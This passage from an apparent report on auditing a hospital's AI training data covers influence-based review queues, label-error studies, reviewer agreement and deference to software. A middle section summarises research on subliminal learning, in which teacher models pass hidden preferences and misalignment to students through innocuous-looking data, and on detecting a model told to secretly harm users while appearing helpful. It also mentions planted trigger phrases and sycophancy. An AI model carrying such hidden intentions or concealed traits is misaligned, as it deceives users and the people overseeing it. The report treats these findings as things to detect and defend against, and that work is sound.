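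Random selection is easy to beat when seven out of eight labels are already correct. The study did not compare its ranking with influence scores, and the ranking ignores how much an error affects the model. In a second experiment, with everyday photographs, relabelling about a third of the training set raised a model's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%. Another method, which prioritises images the model is uncertain about, raised it to 68.3% but corrected far fewer labels. Improved accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the labels are correct, so a hospital needs to measure label quality as well as model accuracy if it wants both.

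Like self-influence, the method can miss a mistake that clinicians repeated throughout the data, as Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge. They add that reviewers may do better with a random selection when more labels are wrong than right.

Rare diseases cause a different problem. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (Khanal, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on skin images in which some conditions are much rarer than others. Cleaning more labels brought no further improvement, because the software kept treating the same examples as clean. This was a harsh test, since the researchers had planted errors in 40% or more of the labels and adapted the method to a single annotator. Their own method adds a measure of how much an example's gradient varies during training, to help separate rare cases from mislabelled ones. Even so,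 in one setting it recognised as clean only about 10% of the correctly labelled images of dermatofibroma, an uncommon skin growth.

Flagging correctly labelled rare cases, such as the dermatofibroma images, does less damage when they go to a dermatologist than when a filter deletes them, because the dermatologist can confirm the labels. But reviewers can make only a limited number of judgements, and if correct rare cases fill the queue, few judgements will be left for the errors.

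### Whether ambiguous cases can wait

Active label cleaning is designed to correct as many labels as possible within a budget, so it puts clear errors first and hard cases last, when the money may have run out. This order suits photographs of cats better than chest X-rays, where the hard cases include faint shadows that turn out to be early tumours. If such an X-ray is wrongly labelled "normal", it trains the model to miss similar tumours.

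There is still a reasonable argument for postponing hard cases, because they take more judgements and some are never settled. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of how well AI models diagnose from medical images, at least two physicians annotated each of 211 cases and senior physicians ruled on the disagreements. Twenty cases remained in dispute even so, and the researchers left them out of their experiments. Ten judgements may well protect more patients if they correct five plain dosing errors than if they all go to one shadow.

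Whether to send an ambiguous example to an expert depends on what is at stake. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that advise patients how urgently to seek care, treats ambiguity as a reason to involve an expert when the risk is high. The hospital could likewise prioritize ambiguous examples by severity, so that an answer about insulin is reviewed before one about sunscreen. The invented score above already does this. It also divides by the number of judgements needed, so subtracting entropy as well would penalize ambiguity twice.

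### Grouping and routing

The software should group nearly identical answers before sending any to reviewers. Answers that repeat the same outdated insulin dose can then enter the queue together, even if each would rank too low to reach a reviewer on its own. Adding up their scores gives only a rough figure, but it is good enough to decide what to read first. An endocrinologist could judge a few of the answers and apply the verdict to the rest.

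Near-duplicates in medicine can differ in the one detail that matters. Software that compares wording treats "10 units" and "100 units" as almost identical. The reviewer should therefore see every number, drug name and "not" that varies within a group of near-duplicates, and should give a separate verdict on any answer that differs in one of these.

Each case then needs a reviewer qualified to judge it. A single ranked list works badly because the target questions affect which specialties get the most cases. If the target were 50 insulin questions, most of the top answers would go to endocrinologists. The hospital's two endocrinologists could not read them all, while its cardiologists would have nothing to do. A better approach is to decide how many judgements each specialty can supply and fill each specialty's queue from its own ranking. Some cases need two specialists, such as an insulin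 dose for a patient with kidney failure. Reviewers also need a "not my field" button so that they don't guess.

Software can safely settle some cases without a specialist, but only where an error would do little harm. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared pairs of models that sorted patients' messages by urgency. Labels the two models agreed on were fairly reliable for self-care but not for urgent review by a clinician. The data included only 26 emergencies, too few to give a reliable result for that category. The study recommends that a person check all ambiguous messages and every urgent or emergency label, even when the models agree. Under this approach, the hospital could move an answer about sunscreen down the queue when the models agree, but not an answer about insulin.

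Ding and colleagues used a cruder rule, sending their panel the questions that a second model had failed five times. At least two clinicians evaluated each question separately, and the team rewrote or removed those on which the clinicians could not agree. The rule catches answers that differ from the second model's, so it would miss a wrong answer that the model also gives. Errors of this kind are the most likely to spread from one AI-written data set to the next.

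### The MedCalc-Bench audit

The closest working model for a queue that sends influential training examples to expert reviewers is *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, an audit of MedCalc-Bench that Stanford researchers published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. The audit ranks cases by how much two labels disagree and uses no influence scores, but it passes cases from software to physicians and then tests the new labels in training.

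MedCalc-Bench consists of about 11,000 patient notes, each with a question whose answer is one of 55 medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke. Its creators had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note and wrote scripts to calculate the score. The Stanford team suspected that many of the resulting labels were wrong, but it used physicians' time only after easier checks had shown that their review was worthwhile.

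The cheapest check was the automated audit that disputed 279 of the 1,047 test labels. Five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each note, question and label, along with the working behind the label, and could look up scoring rules on the web. In one case they detected that GPT-4 had mistaken a haemoglobin value of 17.1 for albumin, a blood protein that can't reach that level in a living patient. A physician picked seven disputed cases from his own field and agreed with the audit on all of them.

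Next, five copies of the same model recomputed every test score, this time without the existing label, so that it could not influence their answers. They could search the web, run calculations, and decline to answer if the note lacked the necessary information. The team generally accepted a new label only if at least four of the five answers agreed, which happened in 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new score differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66, the agreed answer was that no score could be computed. Together these 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set. There was no agreement on the remaining 160 cases.

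The team then ranked the cases by the relative difference between the old and new labels, counting "cannot be computed" as the largest possible difference. It drew 50 from the ranked list and assigned each by field to one of three physicians, all authors of the study: a specialist in children's intensive care, an anaesthesiologist and a radiation oncologist. The physicians worked out the scores without seeing either label and could decline to score a case. They agreed with the new labels in 37 cases (74%) and with the old ones in 10 (20%).

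The team picked these 50 cases from the ones in dispute, so the 20% is not the accuracy of MedCalc-Bench as a whole. The physicians also judged the software wrong in 13 of the 50, so letting it overwrite the labels unchecked would have been a mistake. Only one physician judged each case, and physicians make errors too, as the next section describes.

Some disagreements had no single right answer. A note might cover months of treatment when the question didn't specify which day to score. For methadone, an opioid, an older American guideline converts high doses to morphine equivalents by multiplying by 12, while the current one multiplies by 4.7. Sending such a case to a second or third physician would only use up more of the budget. Someone needs to rewrite the question first, so the hospital's reviewers should be able to return a case as unanswerable and give the reason.

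The researchers also tested whether training on the recomputed labels produced a better model. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original labels and the other with the recomputed ones. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its answer matched the label. On the 50 cases that physicians had scored, both copies started at 28% accuracy. Late in training, the copy with the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy with the recomputed labels averaged 51.9%.

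Software alone produced the new training labels behind that gain, and the physicians judged only test cases. The experiment therefore shows that better labels make a better model and that physicians are useful for measuring the improvement, but it didn't test what their corrections would add to the training data.

The size of the gain also depends on the test cases. The two sets of labels disagreed on all of the 50 cases, so the choice of labels mattered most there. On the 887 test cases with new labels, the gain was 8.7 points, measured against the software's labels. On three other medical tests, it was about one point.

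To use this design, the hospital would also have to take influence and harm into account. If software disputed 27% of the hospital's 100,000 answers and only 2,000 judgements were available, influence would be a sensible way to choose among the 27,000 disputed answers. The size of the disagreement would be a bad way to choose, because a body mass index that is off by half would outrank an insulin dose that is off by a fifth, though the insulin error could be far more dangerous.

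### Reading what nobody flagged

The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit saw none of the 601 cases in which the old and new labels agreed. The new labels came from five copies of the same model, so if the model consistently misunderstood a scoring rule, the copies could have agreed on a wrong label that matched the old one. The physicians also did not see the 160 cases that had no new label because the copies could not agree. When the researchers estimated the error over the whole test set, they nevertheless counted these 160 among the cases where the two labels were within 5% of each other. Having a physician read even a few dozen of these 761 cases would have been more informative than the estimate.

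The hospital needs such a check more than the Stanford team did, because its queue will leave out about 99% of its answers. Suppose clinicians read 300 randomly chosen unflagged answers and find no errors. If 1% of all unflagged answers were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate among unflagged answers is no more than about 1%. In general, when a random sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the sample size.

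An error rate of 1% would still leave nearly 1,000 wrong answers in the training set. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 with no errors, which is more than the entire budget. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the clinicians notice every error. If they notice only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of 1.25%.

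As with the filter's rejects, the hospital should draw extra answers about rare diseases, because a random sample of 300 would include only a few. *CARE-Bench* includes a similar audit, in which reviewers recheck a random sample of apparently clean cases to estimate how many errors the first screening missed.

The answers that the automated filter rejected, like the kneeling workers on the solar-construction sites, don't appear in any ranking, so they need the separate sample of 200 described earlier. The hospital might then divide its budget as follows.

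| Use | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Target set of 50 answers, each checked twice | 100 |
| Random sample of answers the filter rejected | 200 |
| Random sample of unflagged answers | 300 |
| Most influential answers, regardless of doubt | 200 |
| Answers ranked by influence, doubt and harm together | 1,200 |

The last two rows cover 700 answers, at two judgements each. A quarter of the budget goes to randomly chosen answers that nobody has ranked as suspicious, because without them the hospital cannot tell whether its ranking works. Reviewers should get the random answers mixed in with the ranked ones, without knowing which are which, so that they read both with the same suspicion. If they find errors in 30% of the ranked answers and 3% of the random ones, the ranking helps them find ten times as many errors in the same number of answers. If the two rates are about the same, the hospital should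 stop the queue after the first batch and change the target set or the scoring method.

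## Who reviews, how they judge and how often they are wrong

The rest of the audit depends on the reviewers' verdicts on each answer. In the studies below, verdicts varied a good deal, even among licensed clinicians working in their own field. The hospital therefore has to choose its reviewers carefully, keep them from swaying one another, and measure how often they are wrong.

### What counts as qualified

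A medical reviewer needs a licence, but this is the least informative requirement because it shows only that a doctor may treat patients. The reviewer's specialty should also match the question, since a licensed dermatologist is a poor choice to judge an insulin dose. Reviewers also need experience with the review task, because grading written answers on a fixed scale is different work from treating patients.

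Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, had three physicians and three nurse practitioners grade the urgency of readings from patients' home monitors. Each reviewer graded the same 20 readings several times. The most consistent reviewer, a nurse practitioner, gave the same grade every time for 19 of them, while the least consistent, a physician, did so for only 11. Six people are too few to compare the two professions, but the 20 practice cases clearly showed differences in consistency between these reviewers that their job titles did not.

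Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. A reviewer should not have written the answers under review or have a stake in the model's release. Published audits often fall short. The three physicians in the MedCalc-Bench audit were authors of the study, and Kim and colleagues all work at AnsibleHealth, the company whose AI agent they were testing. The hospital has only two endocrinologists, who may well have written some of the insulin answers themselves. The hospital can at least send each answer to someone other than its author and bring in an outsider to settle disputes.

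### What the official texts ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers of medical devices that use AI explain how they established their reference labels, the answers they treat as correct. If clinicians supplied the labels, manufacturers should also describe the clinicians' qualifications and how they resolved differences. The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its publishing plans.

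Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will legally require the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. It counts labelling and cleaning among the practices a developer must manage, but it doesn't say what qualifications a reviewer needs. Article 10 doesn't apply yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 August 2028 in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The hospital's date depends on what its model does, because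 emergency triage is listed in Annex III while medical devices are covered by their own safety laws.

The specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including the management of data sets. None of the three texts appears to require developers to choose examples for review by their influence. A developer could present such a review as evidence of a serious search for errors, but would have to justify the method.

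### One review from start to finish

Blind review is simple for an X-ray, because the software can hide the label and show the image. A written answer is harder to blind, because the reviewer has to read the text that could sway them. When a cardiologist reviews the answer with the mistaken diagnosis of aortic stenosis, the software should therefore show the question first and ask the cardiologist to write down a diagnosis before it reveals the answer. It should hide the influence score, any objection from an AI judge and colleagues' verdicts throughout.

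The cardiologist then records on a short form whether the answer is correct, how badly a patient could suffer if the model repeated it, and which guideline or finding supports the verdict. The fixed form makes verdicts comparable, and the harm rating keeps a misspelt drug name from counting as much as a tenfold overdose.

Reviewers must be able to answer "cannot be decided" or "not my field", because a forced guess would look the same as a considered verdict. When a reviewer can't decide a case, the form should ask what information is missing, since someone may be able to supply it.

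A second cardiologist reads the answer in the same way. A second review matters most when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of a random sample of 300 answers are wrong, and a reviewer catches every error but also rejects 3% of the sound answers. The reviewer will reject about 12 answers, 9 of which are sound. If two reviewers made such mistakes independently, and an answer counted as wrong only if both rejected it, they would wrongly reject about one sound answer in 1,100. Real reviewers share training and habits, so the benefit will be smaller.

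When the two disagree, an adjudicator reads their reasons and decides. The written record for this case might look as follows.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| First reviewer, question only | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy |
| First reviewer, with the answer | Wrong; serious harm possible; the double apical impulse points to a different disease |
| Second reviewer, question only | Probably hypertrophic cardiomyopathy |
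| Second reviewer, with the answer | Cannot be decided without an ultrasound of the heart |
| Adjudicator | Wrong as written; a better answer would name the likelier disease and recommend the ultrasound |

The record should also include the date and the edition of any guideline the reviewers relied on. When a guideline changes, as the one for converting methadone doses did, the hospital can find the verdicts based on the old version. The second reviewer's doubt is also worth recording, because it led to a better correction than replacing one disease with the other.

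### How often experts overturn a label

Screening programmes for diabetic eye disease photograph the retina to find patients who need a specialist. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, studied 736,083 photographs from a national programme in China. Graders with British National Health Service certificates had labelled the photographs, and an algorithm classified the same images. The graders and the algorithm disagreed about whether the patient needed a referral in 67,225 cases.

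The researchers took random samples of these conflicts. Two ophthalmologists read each photograph without knowing what the graders or the algorithm had decided, and a senior ophthalmologist settled their disagreements.

| Graders' label | Algorithm's verdict | Photographs reread | Labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs referral | No referral | 880 | 560 (63.6%) |
| No referral | Needs referral | 2,710 | 140 (5.2%) |

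When the algorithm disagreed with the graders, the chance that the graders were wrong therefore depended heavily on their original grade. If they had seen serious disease and the algorithm had not, they were usually wrong. Where these photographs turned out to show no diabetic damage, the most common probable cause of the mistake was severe short-sightedness. If the graders had seen nothing serious but the algorithm had, the ophthalmologists agreed with the graders about 19 times out of 20. In the remaining cases, the graders had most often missed the marks that laser treatment leaves on the retina.

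The hospital's ophthalmologists would find nearly two errors in every three photographs in the first group, and one in every 19 in the second. If the hospital cared only about errors found per reading, it would send them the first group. But each error in the second group is a case of serious disease that the graders missed, and a model trained on that label would learn to miss it as well.

These errors remained even though the programme sent every photograph that the first grader marked for referral to a second grader, and a more senior grader decided when the two disagreed. Extrapolating from the sample suggests that about 13% of the final referral labels were wrong. The ophthalmologists could also be mistaken, since they judged the same photographs and had no later examination of the patient to check against.

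Wang, Han and colleagues estimate that 1.2% of all the labels were wrong. This counts only errors where the algorithm disagreed with the graders, because nobody reread the 668,858 photographs on which they agreed. Rereading only the disagreements also inflated the algorithm's measured sensitivity, the share of referable photographs it detected. Sensitivity rose from 79.6% to 92.1% after the correction, but it was bound to rise because labels could only be changed to match the algorithm's output. The study used the labels to test the algorithm and did not retrain it on the corrected ones.

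A random sample shows how good the labels are overall. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, drew 1,555 images at random from a training set of microscope pictures of gastric cancer tissue. Each picture had a label for one of eight tissue types. Two pathologists reviewed the sample blind, and agreement between their judgements and the original labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

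kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The eight types were about equally common, so random labelling would match the pathologists about 12.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.82 then corresponds to about 84% agreement, so roughly one label in six conflicted with theirs. The same kappa would mean much higher agreement in a screening programme where two readers each find disease in 5% of patients. Those readers would agree on 90.5% of cases by chance, and their actual agreement would be about 98%. The hospital should therefore ask for the percentage agreement as well as kappa.

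The mislabelled images were mostly of tissue types with indistinct borders, such as mucus, connective tissue and clusters of immune cells. One image was labelled as connective tissue, but both pathologists saw mucus. Feng and colleagues set their rules for correcting or excluding such images in advance, which is good practice because nobody can change the rules to suit a particular case.

### Disagreement, rare cases and deference

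Reviewers agree much less when they judge how serious something is than when they identify what a picture shows, as the pathologists did. In the study of home monitors, three of the six clinicians graded each of 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight. They used four grades, from "not an issue" to "emergency", without seeing one another's grades or any software's.

On average, any two of the three clinicians gave a reading the same grade 59.7% of the time. All three agreed on 42.8% of readings and gave three different grades on 6.6%. Some of this disagreement came from clinicians being inconsistent with themselves, since they repeated their own grade on only 75.8% of the readings they were shown again.

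Agreement also depends on how fine the scale is. Kim and colleagues compared each clinician with the company's AI agent and found that the two agreed exactly 62.1% of the time on average. When they asked only whether someone should act within a day, agreement rose to 83.5%. The hospital should therefore ask reviewers to make only the distinctions it will use. If it treats "mostly correct" and "largely correct" answers alike, offering both choices only creates disagreements for an adjudicator to settle.

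Reviewers also missed many of the emergencies, which made up about 5% of the readings by majority vote. Kim and colleagues checked each clinician against the other two wherever those two agreed. The clinicians recognised 24 of 40 emergencies (60%), while the AI agent recognised 39. One nurse practitioner caught one emergency in eight but flagged 20 of the 21 readings that called for action within a day, so most of these misses were probably emergencies marked "urgent". The agent could also search the patients' full records, while the clinicians worked from a prepared summary.

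The study didn't vary how common emergencies were, so it cannot show whether their rarity caused the misses. It shows that a single reading by a clinician is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The hospital can measure how often its own reviewers catch faults by slipping in answers it already knows are faulty. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Twenty test answers are therefore enough to spot a careless reviewer but too few to rank the good ones.

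An AI's assessment can also sway reviewers. In 17 cases, the AI agent had rated a reading at least two grades more serious than the clinicians' majority had. Two physicians regraded these cases separately, but both could see the agent's full reasoning and the original verdicts. One physician gave a more serious grade than the majority in 15 cases and the other in 16. After discussing the cases, they did not side entirely with the majority in any of them.

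The agent may have been right. It had looked at more of the record, and neither physician graded any of the 17 "not an issue", although the earlier majority had given nine of them that grade. But a persuasive explanation would have produced the same result even if the agent was wrong. To distinguish these possibilities, Kim and colleagues would have needed a second pair of physicians to read the same records without the agent's reasoning.

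Deference to the software may be most worrying where the hospital most needs independent judgement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Chiang and Yin, who found that people tend to rely too heavily on an algorithm for cases unlike those it learned from. An unusual disease is such a case. Having the cardiologist commit to a diagnosis before seeing anything else takes little effort and leaves a record of every time the software changed someone's mind.

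### When one expert shapes the model

Nobody can measure disagreement directly when each case has only one reader, which is probably true of most of the hospital's 100,000 answers. De-Arteaga and colleagues use influence functions to get around this. They developed their method for a child-abuse hotline, where one call worker decides whether a given call needs an investigation.

They first train a model to predict the workers' decisions. Suppose it is almost certain that a worker would investigate a particular kind of call. Perhaps every worker would, or perhaps one worker on the night shift takes nearly all such calls and always investigates. To find out, the researchers calculate how the prediction would change if all of one worker's decisions counted for slightly more:

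influence of one expert = −(1 / number of that expert's cases) × (gradient of the prediction) × (inverse Hessian) × (sum of the gradients of that expert's cases)

This is the influence score from earlier, added up over the expert's cases and divided by the number of cases so that experts don't look influential just because they are busy. The researchers then rank the experts by influence and take the average rank, weighted by influence. The result is 5.5 if ten experts are equally influential and 1 if one expert has all the influence. They also check how much of the influence pushes towards the prediction and how much against it.

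The final model learns from the experts where they appear consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on emergency-department records, with 20 simulated experts deciding who needed priority. A model trained on outcomes alone reached an AUC of 0.80, and the final model reached about 0.86, even when the experts made many mistakes with some patients.

The combined model still scored 0.82 when half of the experts rejected every woman, but its score fell to 0.60 when all of them did, because the method treated their shared prejudice as expertise. A panel of endocrinologists who all followed an outdated guideline would cause the same error.

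On 46,544 real referrals from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the combined model was better than one trained on outcomes alone at identifying reports that a social worker confirmed and families who later received services. The two models were about equally good at predicting which children would be taken into care.

The hospital could use the same calculation to see whose answers most influence its model. If one endocrinologist's habits largely determine what the model says about insulin, an outside endocrinologist should read a sample of that person's answers, even if no single answer ranks high. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a related use, checking how much a poor or malicious labeller could affect a model, but they did not test it. The model may also take on the reviewers' habits if two specialists rewrite hundreds of highly influential answers.

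### Harm that no reader can see

In the cases so far, a careful enough reader could in principle have seen what was wrong, but some training data can change a model without containing anything a reader could find. The greeting and the cherry-tree problem that SafeTulu left out were mild examples. Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, provides much stronger ones.

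Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary by Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

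The effect is real, but its strength varies widely. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with animals, actors and politicians. After training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model that had been told to love Donald Trump, one version of Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a version trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's sequences from an ordinary teacher's reached an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

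Medical answers are prose, so the paraphrase experiment by Gisler and colleagues is more relevant to the hospital. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love dolphins and had it reword sentences about other subjects as faithfully as possible. An AI judge discarded any rewording that strayed from the original meaning. A student model trained on the remaining rewordings preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on an ordinary teacher's rewordings.

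The result was almost the same, 18.1 points, when every sentence insulted dolphins. A reader looking for bias would have concluded that the data were hostile to dolphins. The effect was smaller for eagles, slight for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. No human systematically checked that the rewordings were faithful, so faint clues may have remained in the text.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. It also usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. In one case, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 19.9% under a different one.

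That paper's title goes too far, though. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, produced the effect without LoRA by training only the part of the model that turns words into numbers, even in models that had seemed immune. The effect is strongest when LoRA is used and the standing instruction stays the same throughout, and a hospital with a limited budget is quite likely to do both.

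Software can detect some of these hidden traits. Hu and colleagues' method replaces the model's standing instruction with a set of adjustable numbers and tunes them to make the training data as probable as possible. It then has the model put those numbers into words and keeps the wording that best fits the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the animal the teacher had been told to love. A language model that read examples and proposed instructions named it in none of 20 runs. The method also worked on preference pairs chosen from a real collection because they agreed with a hidden instruction, so an attacker may not need to write any data.

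Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looked for something closer to a safety threat. He told a small model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, had it answer everyday moral dilemmas, and filtered out anything suspicious. He then used the base model, the version from before assistant training, to calculate how probable each answer was from a secretly hostile assistant and from a neutral one. Combining the results for 30 answers distinguished the hostile model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, given the same answers and both possible instructions, scored 0.48, and the model that had written the answers scored 0.36.

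In one answer, the hostile model advised a student to speak privately with a groupmate who was not doing their share. Amram's method rated this answer about twice as likely to come from a secretly hostile assistant as from a secretly friendly one. That is a very weak hint, and the method works by combining many of them. A clinician who judges answers one at a time would have too little evidence to tell which kind of assistant wrote them. The evidence about human readers is indirect, though, because these experiments compared software with other software, not with a panel of specialists.

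Influence scores may also miss such data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found no sign of the teacher's favourite animal in the model's internal activity as it read the data. The gradients partly revealed the animal when the researchers had set the teacher's preference by altering its internal signals, but not when they had set it with an instruction. An influence score is a different test, which compares gradients with those of a target set, and it might still work. But the hospital would need to know which trait to include in that set.

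### What an expert can still contribute

Clinicians are well placed to suggest which trait to look for. Amram's method works only if someone first describes the suspected intention in a sentence or two. A cardiologist could suggest checking whether an assistant plays down chest pain in women, or favours a particular company's drug. A specialist's guess would also help with prevention. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes inoculation prompting, which adds the teacher's hidden instruction to the training examples, so developers have to know or guess what that instruction was.

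Clinicians can also question the models directly. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where training data came from and testing the model that generated them. In these experiments, a plain question about favourite animals exposed a preference that nobody could see in the data. The medical equivalent would be to give the teacher the same case of chest pain many times, half the time with a woman as the patient, and have cardiologists grade the replies without knowing which version each reply answers. Clinicians should test the student the same way after training. Because the trait can disappear under a different standing instruction, they should use the exact instruction the hospital's staff will use.

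To be useful, the record of each review has to name the person or model that wrote the answer. If the cardiologists find that a teacher model rates chest pain as less serious in women than in men, the hospital can trace every other answer that model wrote, including those that two reviewers marked correct.

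## What happens to an example after review

When reviewers judge an answer wrong, developers can correct it, replace it, give it less weight in training or remove it, and their choice can lead to quite different models. Developers may need to act even when an answer is correct. In Koh and Liang's diabetes experiment, the four children's records were accurate, and the remedy was to collect records from more children.

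### Six things to do with an answer

| Action | When it fits | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The answer is right, however unusual | An accurate account of a rare disease |
| Correct | One detail is wrong and the rest is sound | A misplaced decimal point in an insulin dose |
| Rewrite | The question is useful but the answer teaches the wrong thing | The mistaken diagnosis of aortic stenosis |
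| Reduce the weight | The answers are sound but crowd out others | 300 near-copies of one answer about insulin |
| Remove | No good answer is possible, or nobody can trust the source | A question about a test result that the note doesn't contain |
| Collect more | The answer is right but almost alone | The only case of a disease in the training set |

Correcting or rewriting an example is usually better than removing it, because the question stays in the training data. If the hospital deletes the answer about aortic stenosis, its model stops learning the error but has one fewer case to learn from about what a double apical impulse means.

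It is better to remove planted examples than to correct them, since an attacker may have hidden the trigger phrase in the question. The same is true of answers from a teacher model with a hidden bias. Correcting one sentence would leave the rest of the teacher's wording, which was enough to pass on the preference in the dolphin experiment.

Preference pairs are the easiest examples to correct, because the developers only have to swap which answer is marked as preferred. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compared swapping with removal on the OLMo 2 pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, while swapping them reduced it by 78%. With fewer pairs, swapping did worse than removal. Swapping all 30,000 also lowered the model's score on a school maths test from 72.5% to about 68% and made it refuse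 more harmless requests.

Swapping 30,000 marks in bulk presumably reversed some correct ones, which may explain part of that loss. Reviewers could avoid this by checking every pair, but the hospital's 2,000 judgements would cover only a small fraction of that many pairs.

Even removing that many pairs does not reduce some behaviours. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same ranking method to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it, which suggests the habit came from a weak tendency across the whole collection.

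### Why a rare case should stay

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why no software could reliably tell a useful record of a rare disease from a worthless outlier. Suppose one of the hospital's 100,000 answers describes a disease that no other answer mentions. The disease may account for about one question in 100,000, in which case learning the answer will help a future patient, or it may never come up again. A single example looks the same in both cases, so a model has to memorise the useless examples to get the useful ones right.

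Feldman calculates how much the error rate rises when a method fails to learn examples that are the only one from their group. The calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Such examples then make up about 17% of the data. In a task with ten classes, the best possible method errs about 15% of the time, and a method that fails to learn these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

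Feldman's argument applies to software that has only the training data. A cardiologist can also draw on textbooks, colleagues and former patients, and may immediately recognize a strange case as a real disease. This is one of the best theoretical reasons for having a specialist look at an outlier before anyone deletes it, though Feldman doesn't draw that conclusion.

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on photographs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, giving each model a random 70% of the training images. They measured each image's influence by comparing models trained with it to models trained without it. They found 1,015 pairs in which the models had memorised a training image and that image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images,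 774 of which each depended on a single training image.

They then removed all the training images in these pairs and retrained, repeating the comparison 100 times.

| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 that depended on them | 72.1% | 45.4% |

Almost all of the loss in accuracy was on fewer than a tenth of the test images. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy might accept a loss of 2.5 points without noticing that the model had become much worse for patients with uncommon diseases. The experiment may exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the pairs with the strongest influence were mostly near-duplicates, such as photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and these usually showed similar objects in different photographs.

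Reducing the weight of unusual records carries a similar risk. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays to study differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect a model. At the strictest privacy setting, the AUC of a simple model for predicting death, a fairly rare outcome, fell from 0.82 to 0.60. The AUC for predicting whether a stay would exceed three days, which about half did, fell only from 0.69 to 0.60.

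The records of Black patients also lost much of their helpful influence on predictions for other Black patients, and the usual fairness measures did not reveal this. Differential privacy adds random noise as well as capping each record's effect, so the cap may not explain the whole loss. The study also did not involve deleting records, but it is still a good reason not to reduce the weight of every high-influence record automatically.

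### When every example is bad

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI tested what removing examples can achieve when there are no good ones to protect. They used three sets of 6,000 pieces of bad advice and trained on 5,900 from each. Their main model, OLMo 3 7B, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before this training. After removing part of a set, they retrained the model 12 times, once for each combination of four random starting points and three orderings of the data. An AI judge scored the models' answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned.

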